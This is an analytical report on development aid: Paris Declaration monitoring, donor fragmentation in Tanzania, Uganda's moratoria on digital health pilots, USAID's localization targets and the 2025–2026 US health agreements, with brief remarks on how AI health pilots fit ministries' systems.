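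Other measures showed more progress but missed harder targets. A parallel project unit is an office that a donor sets up outside the ministries to run its own project. These units can draw staff away from government by paying more, and they leave ministries with less control. Donors had promised to cut the number of units by two-thirds but cut it by almost a third, from 1,696 to 1,158. The share of aid using the panel's financial systems rose from 40% to 48%, about halfway to the target. Joint missions, in which donors visit together, rose only from 20% to 22% of all missions in the panel. Each visit takes up officials' time, and some governments had introduced quiet periods so that staff could prepare the budget.

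The measure of how much donors use a country's financial systems is an average of three shares: the aid that the government spends through its own budget procedures, the aid it accounts for in its own financial reports, and the aid its own auditors examine. If a donor pays aid into the national treasury but insists on its own reports and auditors, that aid scores one-third. A donor can therefore use country systems for an ordinary project without letting the government spend the money as it likes, although the OECD found that many donors confused using country systems with giving the government that freedom.

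The budget figure is harder to interpret, because recipients influence it too. When aid is missing from the budget, parliament cannot scrutinise it and ministries may pay twice for the same clinic. Donors often caused the gap by giving incomplete or late information. But Rwandan law kept money out of the budget if government bodies had no control over it, and for much the same reason Cambodia left out technical assistance provided as grants. In those cases a low figure accurately reflected the government's lack of control, and pressing the government to record the money would have improved the score without giving the government more control.

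Donors differed widely. Canada, France, Ireland, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom each used country financial systems for at least two-thirds of their bilateral aid to governments, while nine other bilateral donors used them for less than a third. This shows that a donor could keep the promise on a large scale, though it is not a fair ranking because the donors worked in different countries.

Donors could also comply formally while keeping their old habits. Donors tie aid when they require recipients to spend it on goods and services from particular countries, usually the donor's own. Researchers have estimated that this makes aid 15 to 25% less cost-effective. In 2009 donors reported 79% of their bilateral aid as untied, yet 51% of contracts by value still went to suppliers in donor countries. Local firms were free to bid, but many in the poorest countries had little chance of winning.

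### Better systems, but not reliably more use

The Paris bargain assumed that if a government improved its financial systems, donors would send more aid through them, which would strengthen those systems further. Governments did much of their part. The World Bank scores countries' budget and financial management in half-point steps. Of the 52 countries with scores for both 2005 and 2010, 20 rose by at least half a point and 13 fell.

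Donors did not consistently make more use of better country systems. Kosovo and Moldova both scored 4.0 for the quality of their systems in 2010, but donors used Kosovo's systems for 20% of their aid to the government and Moldova's for 70%. A larger share of aid went through Nepal's systems, which scored 2.5, than through Burkina Faso's, which scored 4.5, one of the two best scores in the survey. Afghanistan's score rose by half a point between 2007 and 2010, while the share of aid using its systems almost halved. The OECD called the relationship between quality and use "at best weak" and thought the obstacles to using country systems were more political than technical, including donors' fear of misuse and their reluctance to give up control.

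*Building or Bypassing Recipient Country Systems* (Knack 2013), a World Bank working paper, disputed this. Using the declaration's indicators for 2005 to 2010, Knack found that donors used recipient countries' systems more where those systems were better. This held for the vast majority of donors. It also held when Knack looked only at changes over time within each donor-recipient pair, which rules out explanations based on fixed features such as a shared colonial past. Knack concluded that donors' behaviour was largely consistent with what they had promised.

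The two readings differ less than they seem to. In Knack's 2014 journal version of *Building or Bypassing Recipient Country Systems*, the quality of systems explains a relatively small share of the variation in their use. Suppose each half-point improvement in quality brings another five percentage points of aid through the treasury on average. A statistician with data on many countries could detect that effect, but a finance minister in Kosovo, which has the same quality score as Moldova but is 50 points behind it in the use of its systems, could reasonably doubt that another round of accounting reform would make much difference. Knack's result does refute the stronger charge that donors ignored quality.

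Knack (2013), in *Aid and donor trust in recipient country systems*, tested three explanations for donors' behaviour on data from all three Paris surveys. Donors used a country's systems more when they supplied a larger share of its aid, when the country did better on measures of corruption, and when the public in the donor country supported aid. Knack took the donor's share as a sign of how much of its reputation depended on the country's development. A small donor among many has less to gain from stronger institutions, and may prefer a project it can call its own. Public support at home gives a donor more room to take risks, such as some of the money going missing.

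A recipient government can act against corruption, but it has little influence over how many other donors give it aid, and none over public opinion in Sweden or Japan. So it could meet all its commitments under the declaration and still find donors bypassing its ministries.

### What recipients gained

The survey recorded whether countries and donors had reached a fixed standard by 2010, but its percentages cannot show whether a minister had become better able to refuse a donor's demand. In *The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration*, an independent team (Wood, Betts and colleagues, 2011) examined how relationships had changed, and judged the direction and pace of change. They drew on more than 50 studies carried out over four years in 22 recipient countries and across 18 donor agencies.

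Their verdict was more favourable. They found that, of the five principles, country ownership had advanced the most, alignment and harmonisation unevenly, and managing for results and mutual accountability the least. Aid was far more transparent and far less donor-driven than 20 to 25 years earlier. Donors had once commonly competed with one another and ignored the government's plans, but by 2011 this was unusual enough to attract criticism quickly.

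They also found ample evidence that people, especially in recipient countries, used the declaration's standards to support their demands. A finance official who objects to a separate project office is in a stronger position when the donor has signed a promise to avoid such offices. The donor may still refuse, but it has to explain why, so even a weak agreement that the donor breaks can help the weaker party.

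Most of the recipient governments had made the reforms part of their normal work because better budgeting, procurement and accountability were useful at home. This is good evidence of ownership in the sense of commitment, but weaker evidence of control, since donors had been recommending many of the same reforms for years.

Wood and colleagues were more critical of the donors. They found that the declaration had placed more demands on recipients than on donors, and that donors, with some striking exceptions, had shown less commitment despite having more capacity to change. Most donors wanted a high level of compliance from recipients before reforming their own practices, although the two sides were supposed to make changes together. The overall burden of managing aid had not fallen, and in a few cases shared funds had added to it.

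The evidence on whether aid reform had improved people's lives was mixed. In health, the sector that the country studies examined most closely, better co-ordinated aid had plausibly contributed to better results. But most countries had made little progress in prioritising the poorest, particularly women and girls. The evaluators thought that aid reform could do little about entrenched inequality without a strong national commitment to change.

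There are reasons to discount some of the praise. Countries and agencies volunteered to take part, and each participating government managed the evaluation of its own country, although independent teams carried it out. The World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly, which left a large gap. The comparison with the 1980s and early 1990s covers reforms that began well before 2005, so the declaration cannot account for all of the improvement.

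### National goals, donors' own figures

After Busan, the monitoring passed to the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, a forum of governments, donors and other groups. It measured alignment more directly than the Paris surveys, which had used the share of aid in the budget as a rough proxy. In its 2018 round, which covered 86 countries, donors reported on more than 3,300 new projects, up to six of their largest in each country. For each project, they reported whether its objectives came from the government's plans, whether its indicators came from the government's results framework, and whether the government's own data would track them.

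The OECD's *Walking the talk*, a chapter on the results, reports that 83% of project objectives matched the government's priorities. Only 59% of the indicators came from the government's framework, and national statistics and monitoring systems tracked 50%. All three figures had fallen since 2016. Governments helped to prepare 94% of donors' country strategies and signed off 73%, but 65% used government data to report results. Donors left the government out of about a quarter of the strategy evaluations they planned.

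Donors can easily match their projects to a government's objectives. In the 2011 survey, people in several fragile states said that their national plans did not set priorities, which left donors to design projects around their own preferences. If a plan lists health, roads, schools, farming and justice, nearly any project will match something in it. Relying on the government's figures is harder, because they may be late or may show that the project has failed.

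A national AI strategy that mentions health, education and jobs leaves a developer just as much room. So when a developer claims to serve national priorities, it helps to ask which of the government's own procedures the project will follow, such as procurement rules and audits, and whose data will be used to judge whether the system has worked.

Some of the donors' caution was reasonable, because only 25 of 72 governments reported that timely, regular and accurate data existed for most of the indicators in their own frameworks. But the OECD found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of a national strategy and donors' use of it, and concluded that the decision to align more closely seemed to depend on the donor. Donors' use of country financial systems had increased since 2016, mainly among donors that had been in a country for a long time and sent more of their money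 through the public sector. This fits Knack's finding that a donor's stake in a country matters.

### The record in 2026

The latest monitoring round ran from 2023 to 2026 and drew on reports from 44 recipient governments and 93 donors and other providers. The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective* (2026) reports that 41% of aid was on national budgets, down from 61% in 2018. Donors' use of governments' results frameworks had stagnated, and their use of national data and systems was "particularly low and declining". Although governments' financial management had improved in key areas, donors made only modest use of national financial management systems and particularly little use of national procurement systems.

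The 41% equals the 2010 result, but the match does not show that nothing changed in between. The Paris survey covered 78 countries, the 2018 round 86 and the latest one 44, and a change in who reports can move an average by itself. If 80 countries received equal amounts of aid, and half recorded 80% of it in their budgets while the other half recorded 40%, the average would be 60%. If 35 of the better performers then dropped out, the average would fall to about 44%, although no country had changed its practice. The indicators and methods have also changed since Paris, so the figures for 2010 and 2026 do not form a single trend.

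However, the fall since 2018 is large, and other evidence gives little sign of improvement. The OECD calculates that the untied share of its donor members' combined aid fell from 82% in 2017 to 79% in 2024. Fewer than two-thirds of donors and other providers published their strategies for individual countries. Donors still gave governments too little information about future spending, which makes it hard to plan for the staff and medicines a clinic will need after the current budget ends.

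Almost all recipient governments had a national development plan, which the Paris negotiators had chosen as their test of ownership, but only around half published reports on its progress. Parliaments tended to receive information about aid only when they asked for it. Without published reports, a citizen might be able to read the plan but have no way to find out what the government or its donors had done to carry it out.

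By May 2026, 22 recipient governments had met donors and other groups to discuss their results. Donors again agreed to align more closely with country systems and to use more national data. The United Nations Development Programme's *Annual Status Report 2025* (2026) describes growing momentum behind a new "2030 Pact" on effective development co-operation. Calleja, Cichocka and Casadevall Bellés (2026), in *What Will It Mean for Development Agencies to Be Effective*, argue that progress may now depend less on restating principles than on whether agencies are organised to act on them. Donors had already promised in Paris and Accra to use country systems, and a new pact would need to change their agencies' rules and incentives to achieve more.

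## Too many donors at once: Tanzania's missions and Uganda's halt to digital health pilots

In the Paris Declaration, donors promised to make more of their visits jointly and to close separate project offices. One donor may reasonably ask for a visit, a quarterly report and a separate bank account for each project. But if 30 donors each run five projects on those terms, the government must keep 150 accounts and write 600 reports every year. Even though no donor has dictated a policy, the officials who might have written one are busy with the reports. Economists call this fragmentation, the division of aid among many donors and projects, each with its own rules and reports.

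### Tanzania's visitors

More than 50 official aid agencies worked in Tanzania in the mid-2000s (Harrison and Mulley 2007, *Tanzania*). In 2004 the country received about $1.75 billion in aid, equivalent to around 40% of government spending. Tanzania depended heavily on its donors as a group, but none of the five largest sent it more than 5% of their own aid.

The OECD's *2008 Survey on Monitoring the Paris Declaration* (2008) counted 407 donor missions to Tanzania in 2007, or nearly eight a week. The World Bank alone sent 149. Only 16% of all missions were joint, down from 17% two years earlier. The total adds up each donor's reported missions, so a visit by two donors counts twice, and there were somewhat fewer separate visits.

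Donors also handled their money differently. Almost all of the United Kingdom's $196 million for the government went through Tanzania's own budget, reporting and audit procedures. The United States spent $184 million on the government sector, but the national budget listed only $2 million of American aid. The government's accounts for 2007 recorded 61% of the aid that all donors had scheduled for that year, down from 70% in 2005.

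When a donor paid a project's bills directly, officials could enter the spending in the treasury's system afterwards, using what they called dummy vouchers. The government counted this money as spent through its own budget procedures, although the treasury had never held it. The process took many steps, and many ministries did not know it existed.

### Attempts to limit the load

Relations between Tanzania and its donors broke down in 1994, when donors froze their programmes, mainly over the state of the government's finances. Denmark paid for an independent group of three foreign and two Tanzanian experts, led by the Canadian economist Gerry Helleiner, to examine the relationship. Their 1995 report described ministers and officials "overwhelmed" by donors' demands on their time, and "project islands" with no connection to Tanzanian policies or institutions. The group also criticised the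 government for its passivity, and thought it could impose much more authority on donors if it wanted to.

In 1997 the two sides agreed on a non-binding list of changes. Helleiner and the government went ahead with the donors who were willing to change and left the others alone. Two years later Helleiner graded progress on 18 objectives from A to F. He gave the government an A+ for leading public spending reviews. He gave donors a C for rationalising their consultation meetings and a D for standardising their information and reporting systems, the two changes that would have saved officials the most time.

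The government then introduced "quiet times" from April to August, when donors were to stay away while officials prepared the budget and took it through parliament. ESRF's *Enhancing Aid Relationships in Tanzania* (2005), a report by monitors the government and donors had jointly appointed, found that donors largely respected the quiet times, though some thought they were too long. The quiet times protected the budget season but did not reduce the total number of visits. If donors had kept all 407 missions of 2007 out of those five months, officials would have received more than 13 a week for the rest of the year.

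Co-ordination takes time too. Donors met monthly among themselves, formed sub-groups for particular issues, and sat with officials on other groups for public spending, budget support, aid strategy and individual sectors. ESRF reported that too few officials came to some of the technical meetings. The main group overseeing the aid strategy and harmonisation had not met as planned. *The Paris Declaration evaluation and the road to Busan* (Rafiei, 2011) pointed out that evaluators of the Declaration later found a clear fall in the administrative burden only in Malawi. In Vietnam and Senegal, the costs of managing aid had risen or were likely to.

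The Tanzanian government did gain some control. By 2005 it had been drafting its own letters of intent, which set out its promises to the IMF, for three years, and the finance ministry had become more assertive. But most other ministries still had little control over policy, and the government avoided refusing donors who ignored its aid strategy because officials feared driving them away. ESRF saw no evidence for this fear, but added that a government needs confidence in its own priorities before it can refuse.

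Projects also appealed to officials because running them often brought power and resources. ESRF wanted the government to address these incentives as part of pay reform. A ministry that accepts a project gets the vehicles and the training, while the finance ministry has to fit one more donor into the national accounts. So each ministry can sensibly accept projects even when the government as a whole would be better off with fewer.

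### Measuring fragmentation

Economists often measure fragmentation with an index. If *s* is one donor's share of a country's aid, the index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

*F* = 1 − Σ*s*².

The index is the chance that two dollars of aid, picked at random, came from different donors. With a single donor it is 0. Four equal donors give 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, and 20 equal donors give 1 − 20 × 0.05² = 0.95. If one donor supplies 81% and 19 others supply 1% each, the index is only about 0.34, because the largest donor's share makes up nearly all of the sum of squared shares.

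The OECD figures for Tanzania in 2007 list 22 donors, counting the United Nations agencies as one. Their shares of the aid produce an index of about 0.89, roughly the value for nine donors giving equal amounts.

The index measures how the money is divided, which can be a poor guide to the work it creates. A country with an index of 0.34 still has 20 donors, and the 19 small ones may each want a meeting with the minister. Tanzania's donors made very different demands for the money they gave:

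| Donor | Aid in 2007 | Missions | Aid per mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | $210 million | 7 | $30 million |
| United States | $265 million | 28 | $9.5 million |
| Norway | $80 million | 25 | $3.2 million |
| World Bank | $419 million | 149 | $2.8 million |
| United Nations | $69 million | 75 | $0.9 million |

If Norway and the United Kingdom had swapped habits, officials' schedules would have looked different, but the index would have stayed the same. It would also have stayed the same if all 22 donors had paid into one fund with one annual report, or if each had split its money into 50 projects. The index contains no information about who chose the projects.

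### Who bears the cost when an official leaves

Donors do damage beyond the lost time if they also hire the officials. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modelled a donor deciding whether to hire government administrators to manage its own projects. A skilled administrator improves the donor's project, but other projects suffer when that person leaves the ministry. In the model, a donor hires fewer administrators if it funds a larger share of the other projects or cares more about whether other donors' projects succeed.

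A simplified example shows why. Suppose that hiring a ministry's best accountant adds 3 to the value of a donor's project and takes a total of 10 from all the other projects. A donor that funds half of the other projects would lose 5 through them, so it leaves her at the ministry. A donor that funds a twentieth of them would lose only 0.5, so it hires her. Each of 20 small donors can have good reasons to make this choice, and the ministry may lose most of its accountants as a result.

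Knack and Rahman's cross-country results agreed with the model. In an earlier version of the paper, which used an index of bureaucratic quality for 1982 to 2001, higher fragmentation was associated with declines in that quality. This does not prove that fragmentation caused the declines, since donors may prefer to set up their own small projects where a government is already getting weaker.

Later research found less harm. Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, in *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, reported few negative effects on economic growth, school enrolment or bureaucratic quality, except where the recipient lacked administrative capacity. In a 2017 study, Gehring and co-authors found that the effects depended on the sector and on how they measured fragmentation. The measure matters because the country with 20 equal donors and the country with one dominant donor are equally fragmented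 by a simple count of donors, but score 0.95 and 0.34 on the index.

The exception matters because many of the countries that depend most on aid are short of administrators. Twenty donors might be a nuisance to a government with 500 trained accountants but a serious problem for one with 50.

### Why a government might want several donors

Having a single donor would mean far fewer meetings, but the recipient would find that donor hard to refuse. In the country where one donor supplies 81% of the aid, a quarrel with that donor puts all of that share at risk. Tanzania's largest donor in 2007, the World Bank, supplied 22% of its aid, and the United Kingdom supplied 11%. Tanzania could have lost either one and still had most of its aid. By this measure, fragmentation strengthens the recipient's bargaining position.

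Competition between donors could also improve what they offer. Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, argued that aid agencies face too little of it. He imagined a poor man in rural Ethiopia who wants the pothole outside his house repaired. Dozens of agencies review the national plan that might pay for the repair, but the man can't choose between them, and if nothing happens he doesn't know which one to complain to. Easterly wanted experiments with markets in which poor people could say what they need and find someone willing to provide it.

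The advantage disappears if donors act together, as they did when they froze aid to Tanzania in 1994. Co-ordination makes joint action easier. By 2005 donors were increasingly judging Tanzania by a shared list of reforms, and the government planned a joint strategy to replace each donor's separate one. This saves officials from negotiating the same point many times, but the government might lose bargaining power because every donor knows when it misses a shared target.

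### Uganda stops new digital health projects

Uganda's health ministry had a similar problem with software. Between about 2005 and 2010, charities, aid agencies and universities tested many uses of mobile phones in health care, such as reporting medicine shortages by text message. A map of Uganda's pilots in 2010 became notorious among specialists for the number and spread of potentially redundant projects it showed, according to *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*.

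David McCann, a software developer at UNICEF, described the result in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (2012). One project might track medicines in Moroto on Samsung phones while another did much the same in Gulu on BlackBerries, and the two probably could not share data. When the ministry asked whether one agency's application could exchange data with others, the agency replied that in theory it could, because it used a relational database. Meanwhile, one of the ministry's specialists was moving dozens of old databases into DHIS2, free software for health statistics that the ministry had chosen as its national system in 2011.

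In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry halted all new digital health projects until it had written guidelines, as Zere explained on the website of CEHURD, a Ugandan health rights organisation. Projects could still go ahead with the ministry's approval. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that the ministry required future projects to exchange data with other systems, be able to last, and comply with its laws and data requirements. This was stricter than Tanzania's approach, which had mostly been to ask donors to co-operate.

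McCann saw the halt as a sign that the ministry was ready to take ownership. Some readers of the article disagreed. One warned that strict vetting could shut out small, inventive groups and favour well-connected projects. The reader also described a remote district in another East African country that had to abandon a regional system it used well, because the capital had imposed a version of DHIS2 that was not yet ready. In such a case, the ministry can gain control while the district's health workers lose it. Another reader wanted the Ugandan ministry to fix the format of the data and let projects choose their own devices and software.

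That suggestion would keep some of the benefits of competition. If every supplier stores records in the same format, a ministry can switch suppliers and keep its records. Without a shared format, a ministry with 20 suppliers may have less choice than it seems, because leaving any of them means losing data.

### One system that fitted

mTrac was one of the few projects the ministry approved for expansion. Health workers use it to text weekly reports of diseases and medicine stocks. Its designers built it around a form the ministry already used, and it passes its data to DHIS2. By March 2013 it covered every government health facility in all 112 districts.

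Huang and colleagues report that shortages of a key malaria medicine fell from 25% to 14% in the 18 months after mTrac was introduced. They do not compare this with places that lacked the system, and shortages also depend on how much medicine arrives. Blaschke and McCann both worked for UNICEF, which had developed the software mTrac was built on, so the two most favourable accounts come from people whose employer had a stake in the outcome.

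The paper records failures. Village volunteers also began reporting their stocks, but the ministry had to suspend this because the supply chain could not respond to the shortages they reported. Many districts with low reporting rates kept running out of medicines even though the information they needed to act was available.

Even after approval, mTrac was only partly Ugandan. The United Kingdom's aid department had proposed taking it nationwide within a year, and international donors paid most of the initial $4.5 million. The ministry took on some of the running costs, but not the text messages. It controlled the form and the database but still depended on others for the money to collect the data.

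### More pilots, and another halt

The ministry made a national policy a key condition for lifting the halt. It was still consulting on priorities in January 2015, when it sent 315 invitations to a workshop in Kampala, according to *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment*. The World Health Organization (WHO) helped draft the policy and described it as largely informed by the WHO's own toolkit. Using a good template saves time, but it makes the policy weaker evidence that Uganda set its own agenda.

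A strategy for 2017 to 2021 went further, as the ministry planned to certify all investments in digital health against a national framework, monitor compliance and act on violations, according to *Health information exchange policy and standards for digital health systems in africa*. Its next plan was dated January 2021 and covered the five years to mid-2025, but the ministry launched it only in May 2023.

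By then Uganda had hosted more than 50 digital health pilots in a decade, and many were redundant. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) blamed donors and other partners for being reluctant to connect projects to national systems. Separate funding had also left the country with isolated systems for tracking diseases. The government announced a halt to pilots, but Clare Ashaba, who wrote the article, doubted that it would change much because the government had announced one before.

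The first halt had given the ministry a say over new projects, but agencies still had their own budgets and results to report. Projects also depended on those budgets to survive, and *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* describes many that stalled when donors stopped paying. Kenya had much the same combination of donor funding, duplication and weak ownership by the health ministry, according to *Assessing the feasibility of eHealth and mHealth*.

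Duplication has causes other than donors. China's government itself spent about $100 million on a national disease reporting system, but hospitals had chosen their own record software, and Huang and colleagues found that staff had to enter the same cases twice.

### When the next pilot uses AI

Uganda's ministry was also exploring chatbots in 2023, to provide information and support in areas where people struggle to reach health services. It planned to check whether new tools were feasible, effective and sustainable in Uganda before adopting them. Tools that each pass such checks can still work badly together. A clinic might have one assistant for HIV, another for malaria and a third for referrals, all from different developers and all with good test results. A shared data format would let them use the same patient record, but they could still give conflicting advice about whether a feverish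 child needs to go to hospital, and the nurse would have to decide which advice to follow.

Developers can easily start new pilots because they can copy a model cheaply, but even when a trial is free, the ministry still has to train staff, check the results and answer for mistakes. Some governments already deal with several partners at once, as Rwanda does with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation.

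A developer that claims to serve a country's health goals should therefore be able to name the other systems in the same clinics and explain how its own will work with them. The ministry should also ask whether it could drop the system and keep the patients' records. If it could not, each new pilot would add a supplier that the ministry could not refuse without losing records.

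## American aid: the pledge to fund local organisations and the health agreements of 2025 and 2026

Uganda's health ministry dealt with dozens of funders, but a government or charity with only one may still have little say over what the money is for. The United States has twice promised recipients more control in recent years. In 2021 its aid agency, USAID, pledged to pay a much larger share of its money directly to local organisations. After the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, the State Department began signing health agreements that pay governments directly. Both changes affected who received the money more than who decided what it was for.

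### A quarter of the money

Samantha Power, who then ran USAID, announced two targets in November 2021. By the 2025 fiscal year, a quarter of the agency's funding would go directly to local partners. By 2030, at least half of its programmes would allow local people to lead in setting priorities, designing and running activities, and measuring results. The second target came closer to agenda-setting.

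USAID (2023) counted as local any person, organisation or company based and legally organised in the country where it did the work. By that definition, local partners received 10.2% of eligible funding in 2022, which Devex, a news service for the aid industry, described as the highest level in at least a decade. The share fell the next year (USAID, *FY 2023 Localization Progress Report Summary*, 2024) and then rose to a new high (Miolene, *What's inside USAID's latest localization report?*, 2025).

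| Fiscal year | Direct funding for local partners | Share of eligible funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | nearly $1.6 billion | 10.2% |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | 9.6% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 11.2% |

The 2024 figures imply eligible funding of about $17 billion. A quarter of that would have been more than $4.2 billion, over twice what local partners received. The administration dismantled USAID before the agency could report a result for 2025, but nothing in the first three years suggests that it would have come close to a quarter.

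Devex's *USAID and localization* reports that the target's definition of "eligible" funding also excluded around half of the agency's funding, including money for other governments and for multilateral bodies. The office that handled most of USAID's external funding spent $38.1 billion in 2023, so the $1.5 billion for local partners came to about 4% of it. Excluding governments made less difference, since adding direct payments to partner governments raises the 2024 figure only slightly, to 12.1%, according to DevelopmentAid.

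The definition of "local" was contentious too. USAID accepted that an international brand could have a local entity, citing Deloitte Tanzania as an example. Deloitte's Tanzanian accountants live and pay taxes in Tanzania, but a village health committee might not feel that they represent it. The transparency group Publish What You Fund recalled in *A fair share?* that, before the first results came out, it had calculated that the choice of method could determine whether local organisations received an extra $1.4 billion or more each year. Its chief executive, Gary Forster, nevertheless praised USAID for releasing the underlying data, which few other donors had done. The data let outsiders see which organisations the agency had counted as local.

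The share of funding that went to local partners varied by sector and region. In 2023 it was more than 20% for health and 22% for Africa. The number of local partners reached a record that year, although their overall share of funding fell.

### Earmarks, audits and large contractors

Power told Congress that the targets would be hard to hit, according to Devex's *What's stopping USAID from localizing?*. Congress was part of the reason, because it earmarks much of the aid budget, fixing the amounts for subjects such as HIV, malaria or basic education before USAID's staff abroad talk to anyone. The law behind PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, for years reserved 10% of the money for orphans and vulnerable children. A district where road injuries were the main concern could not have spent PEPFAR's money on them, even if a local organisation received it.

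Audit rules favoured large organisations because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small grant as for a large one. USAID required foreign organisations that spent $750,000 or more of its money in a year to commission an audit. If accounting and audits cost $60,000 a year, they would take up 6% of a $1 million grant but 0.1% of a $60 million contract.

Large contractors already had the accountants and lawyers, and using them saved USAID work because an official with $50 million to spend could sign one contract instead of choosing, negotiating and supervising 50 grants of $1 million. As a result, 25 organisations received 60% of the money USAID committed in 2017, according to its 2018 procurement strategy. A large contractor could pass some of its money to local groups, but the contractor would then write their instructions.

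Meeting the first target would not have removed these limits. USAID's *Growing Momentum* (2024) recorded whether each activity had used at least one good practice for local leadership. The share was 64% for implementation, 56% for monitoring and evaluation, and 48% for design. Even by this low standard, local people led least often at the design stage, which determined what the activity would be. An AI developer could likewise choose a system's task at headquarters and then hire local firms to install and support the system, so hiring local firms is weak evidence of local control.

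### Why those who pay keep the agenda

Martens, Mummert, Murrell and Seabright give a general explanation in *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid* (2002), starting from the fact that the taxpayers who fund aid are not the people who receive it. Parents at a school built with aid cannot vote out the officials responsible or withhold payment, so their complaints have little influence.

The agency responds to other people's demands instead. Legislators want money spent on causes their voters care about. Contractors and charities in the donor country want work and, unlike the parents, can lobby for it. The agency's managers struggle to tell whether a project abroad has improved anyone's life, but they can easily see whether staff have spent the budget, followed the rules and avoided a scandal. Seabright argued that when a job has several tasks, people put their effort into the ones that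 supervisors can check.

Even a well-meaning official can respond to this. Suppose a local group's project would bring benefits worth 100 and a contractor's project benefits worth 70, but the local group is three times as likely to lose some receipts. An official who picks the contractor loses nothing personally from the 30 in forgone benefits, while one who picks the local group may have to explain missing receipts to an inspector. A legislature also owes it to its voters to ask where their taxes went. So the funder will keep some control even if everyone involved sincerely favours local leadership.

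The explanation fits USAID's figures. Congress and the agency give up little control when local people carry out a project, but if local people also choose its purpose, their choice could conflict with an earmark.

AidData, a research centre at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has surveyed officials in recipient countries about donors' influence. Its first large survey, in 2014, covered about 6,700 policymakers and practitioners in 126 low- and middle-income countries. They rated each donor on how useful its advice was, how much it influenced the reform agenda and how much it helped carry reforms out. *Listening to Leaders* (2015) reported that multilateral bodies scored higher than individual donor governments on all three, and that donors that relied heavily on technical assistance had less influence over reforms. The World Bank again ranked at or near the top for influence in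 the 2017 and 2020 surveys.

Multilaterals had more influence in 2014 than large donor governments such as the United States, which suggests that influence does not depend on money alone. One possible reason is that recipient governments are members of bodies like the World Bank and may find those bodies' advice easier to accept.

The survey does not test the whole explanation, though. AidData asked about influence over the government's reforms, whereas Martens and co-authors were mainly concerned with the agency's own projects. The United States could choose every detail of an HIV clinic that a contractor runs, and a health ministry official could still truthfully report that the US had little influence on national policy. A funder therefore has more control over how its own money is spent than over the recipient's plans. The difference matters less when the funder's money pays for most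 of a national programme, as it did for HIV in Zambia.

### The agreements that replaced USAID's programmes

The State Department released its America First Global Health Strategy on 18 September 2025. *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes the agreements that followed as five-year plans for 2026 to 2030. Each partner government pledges to spend more on health while the United States spends less, and the plans aim to move programmes to "long-term country ownership".

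Kenya signed one of the first health agreements. The United States is to put $1.6 billion over five years directly into Kenyan government health institutions, bypassing charities, according to allAfrica's *Kenya, U.S. Sign Major Pact to Boost Disease Surveillance* (2026). Kenya will gradually take more than 13,000 American-supported health workers into its public health system. Donors had promised since the Paris Declaration to work through governments, but most were slow to do it. The new agreements go further towards this than USAID's target for local partners did.

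It is harder to tell how much new money the governments have promised. KFF warns that a co-financing figure may be either the increase over 2025 or the country's total spending. A government that already spends $100 million a year could pledge $500 million over five years without increasing its spending.

### What seven texts contain

The State Department posted five of the agreements on its website on 13 March 2026 and took them down days later. Two more leaked. In June, Human Rights Watch published an assessment of all seven, which are with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. The organisation campaigns against some of the terms, but it quotes the texts and notes where one country's terms are better than another's.

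All seven agreements tie American money to domestic health spending and to health results such as progress against HIV. If a government falls short, the United States may reduce or end the funding. Human Rights Watch accepts that such co-financing terms are standard but objects that patients have little protection when a government misses a target. In the Ethiopian, Rwandan and Mozambican agreements, the United States promises only its "best efforts" to give 180 days' notice. Uganda negotiated stronger protections: a joint investigation of the causes of a shortfall, 180 days to correct it, and cuts only as a last resort.

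Six of the texts let American auditors see any data they need at up to 5% of health facilities or programmes, selected at random, and Mozambique's sets the limit at 4%. Uganda's text allows unannounced visits. One purpose of the audits is to check compliance with a 1973 American law that bars foreign aid from paying for abortion as a method of family planning. Mozambique permits abortion up to 12 weeks, and Human Rights Watch fears that administrators there may refuse legal abortions to avoid endangering the health budget. This is a prediction, but a reasonable one, because an auditor's finding could also affect funding for HIV and malaria.

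Six governments also agreed to negotiate wider arrangements for sharing health data, but left important details for later. The texts are vague enough to cover individual patients' records, including HIV status, as well as district totals. Human Rights Watch reports terms of five to ten years for most countries and 25 years for Rwanda. Uganda's text places data sharing under its national privacy law, while Kenya's does so only for information shared for audits.

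Five of the texts (Ethiopia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda) link health money to sharing biological specimens and genetic data from new diseases with epidemic potential. The detailed terms are not public, but a leaked template would let the United States pass the material to up to ten American organisations outside government that can develop tests or treatments. If a treatment came mainly from a country's specimens, the United States would give priority to that country's requests, but only after meeting American needs and only if funds allowed. The signed versions may differ from the template. Nigeria, for example, obtained a committee that must approve each transfer.

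Civil society groups had no part in negotiating the health agreements. USAID often paid community organisations to reach people who avoid public clinics, including gay men in Uganda, where same-sex conduct is punishable by up to life in prison. Paying the government instead gives the health ministry more control over HIV care, but those patients may lose the only clinics they trusted.

### Washington's case

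The State Department presents the agreements as a way to end dependence. Its announcement for Zambia, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026), stresses greater Zambian investment, stronger accountability and "a clear path toward self-reliance". The old arrangements had not produced self-reliance, since many governments still relied on Washington for medicines and nurses' pay after two decades of PEPFAR.

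Accountability was also a practical concern. In 2025 the United States announced it would withdraw $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over what it called "systemic theft" of donated medicines. Zambia's government itself dismissed all 150 workers at its medical supplies agency shortly before signing the new agreement. American officials also point out that diseases cross borders. Rapid access to specimens from an outbreak can speed up the development of tests and vaccines for everyone.

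The American embassy in Zimbabwe made a similar defence in allAfrica's *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal* (2026). A spokesperson called co-investment, financial transparency and specimen sharing "very reasonable conditions", denied that the United States had sought Zimbabweans' private data, and noted that Zimbabweans had benefited from American treatments and vaccines for decades. According to the article, Washington had successfully presented the same programme to 34 countries, with $14.3 billion in health funding.

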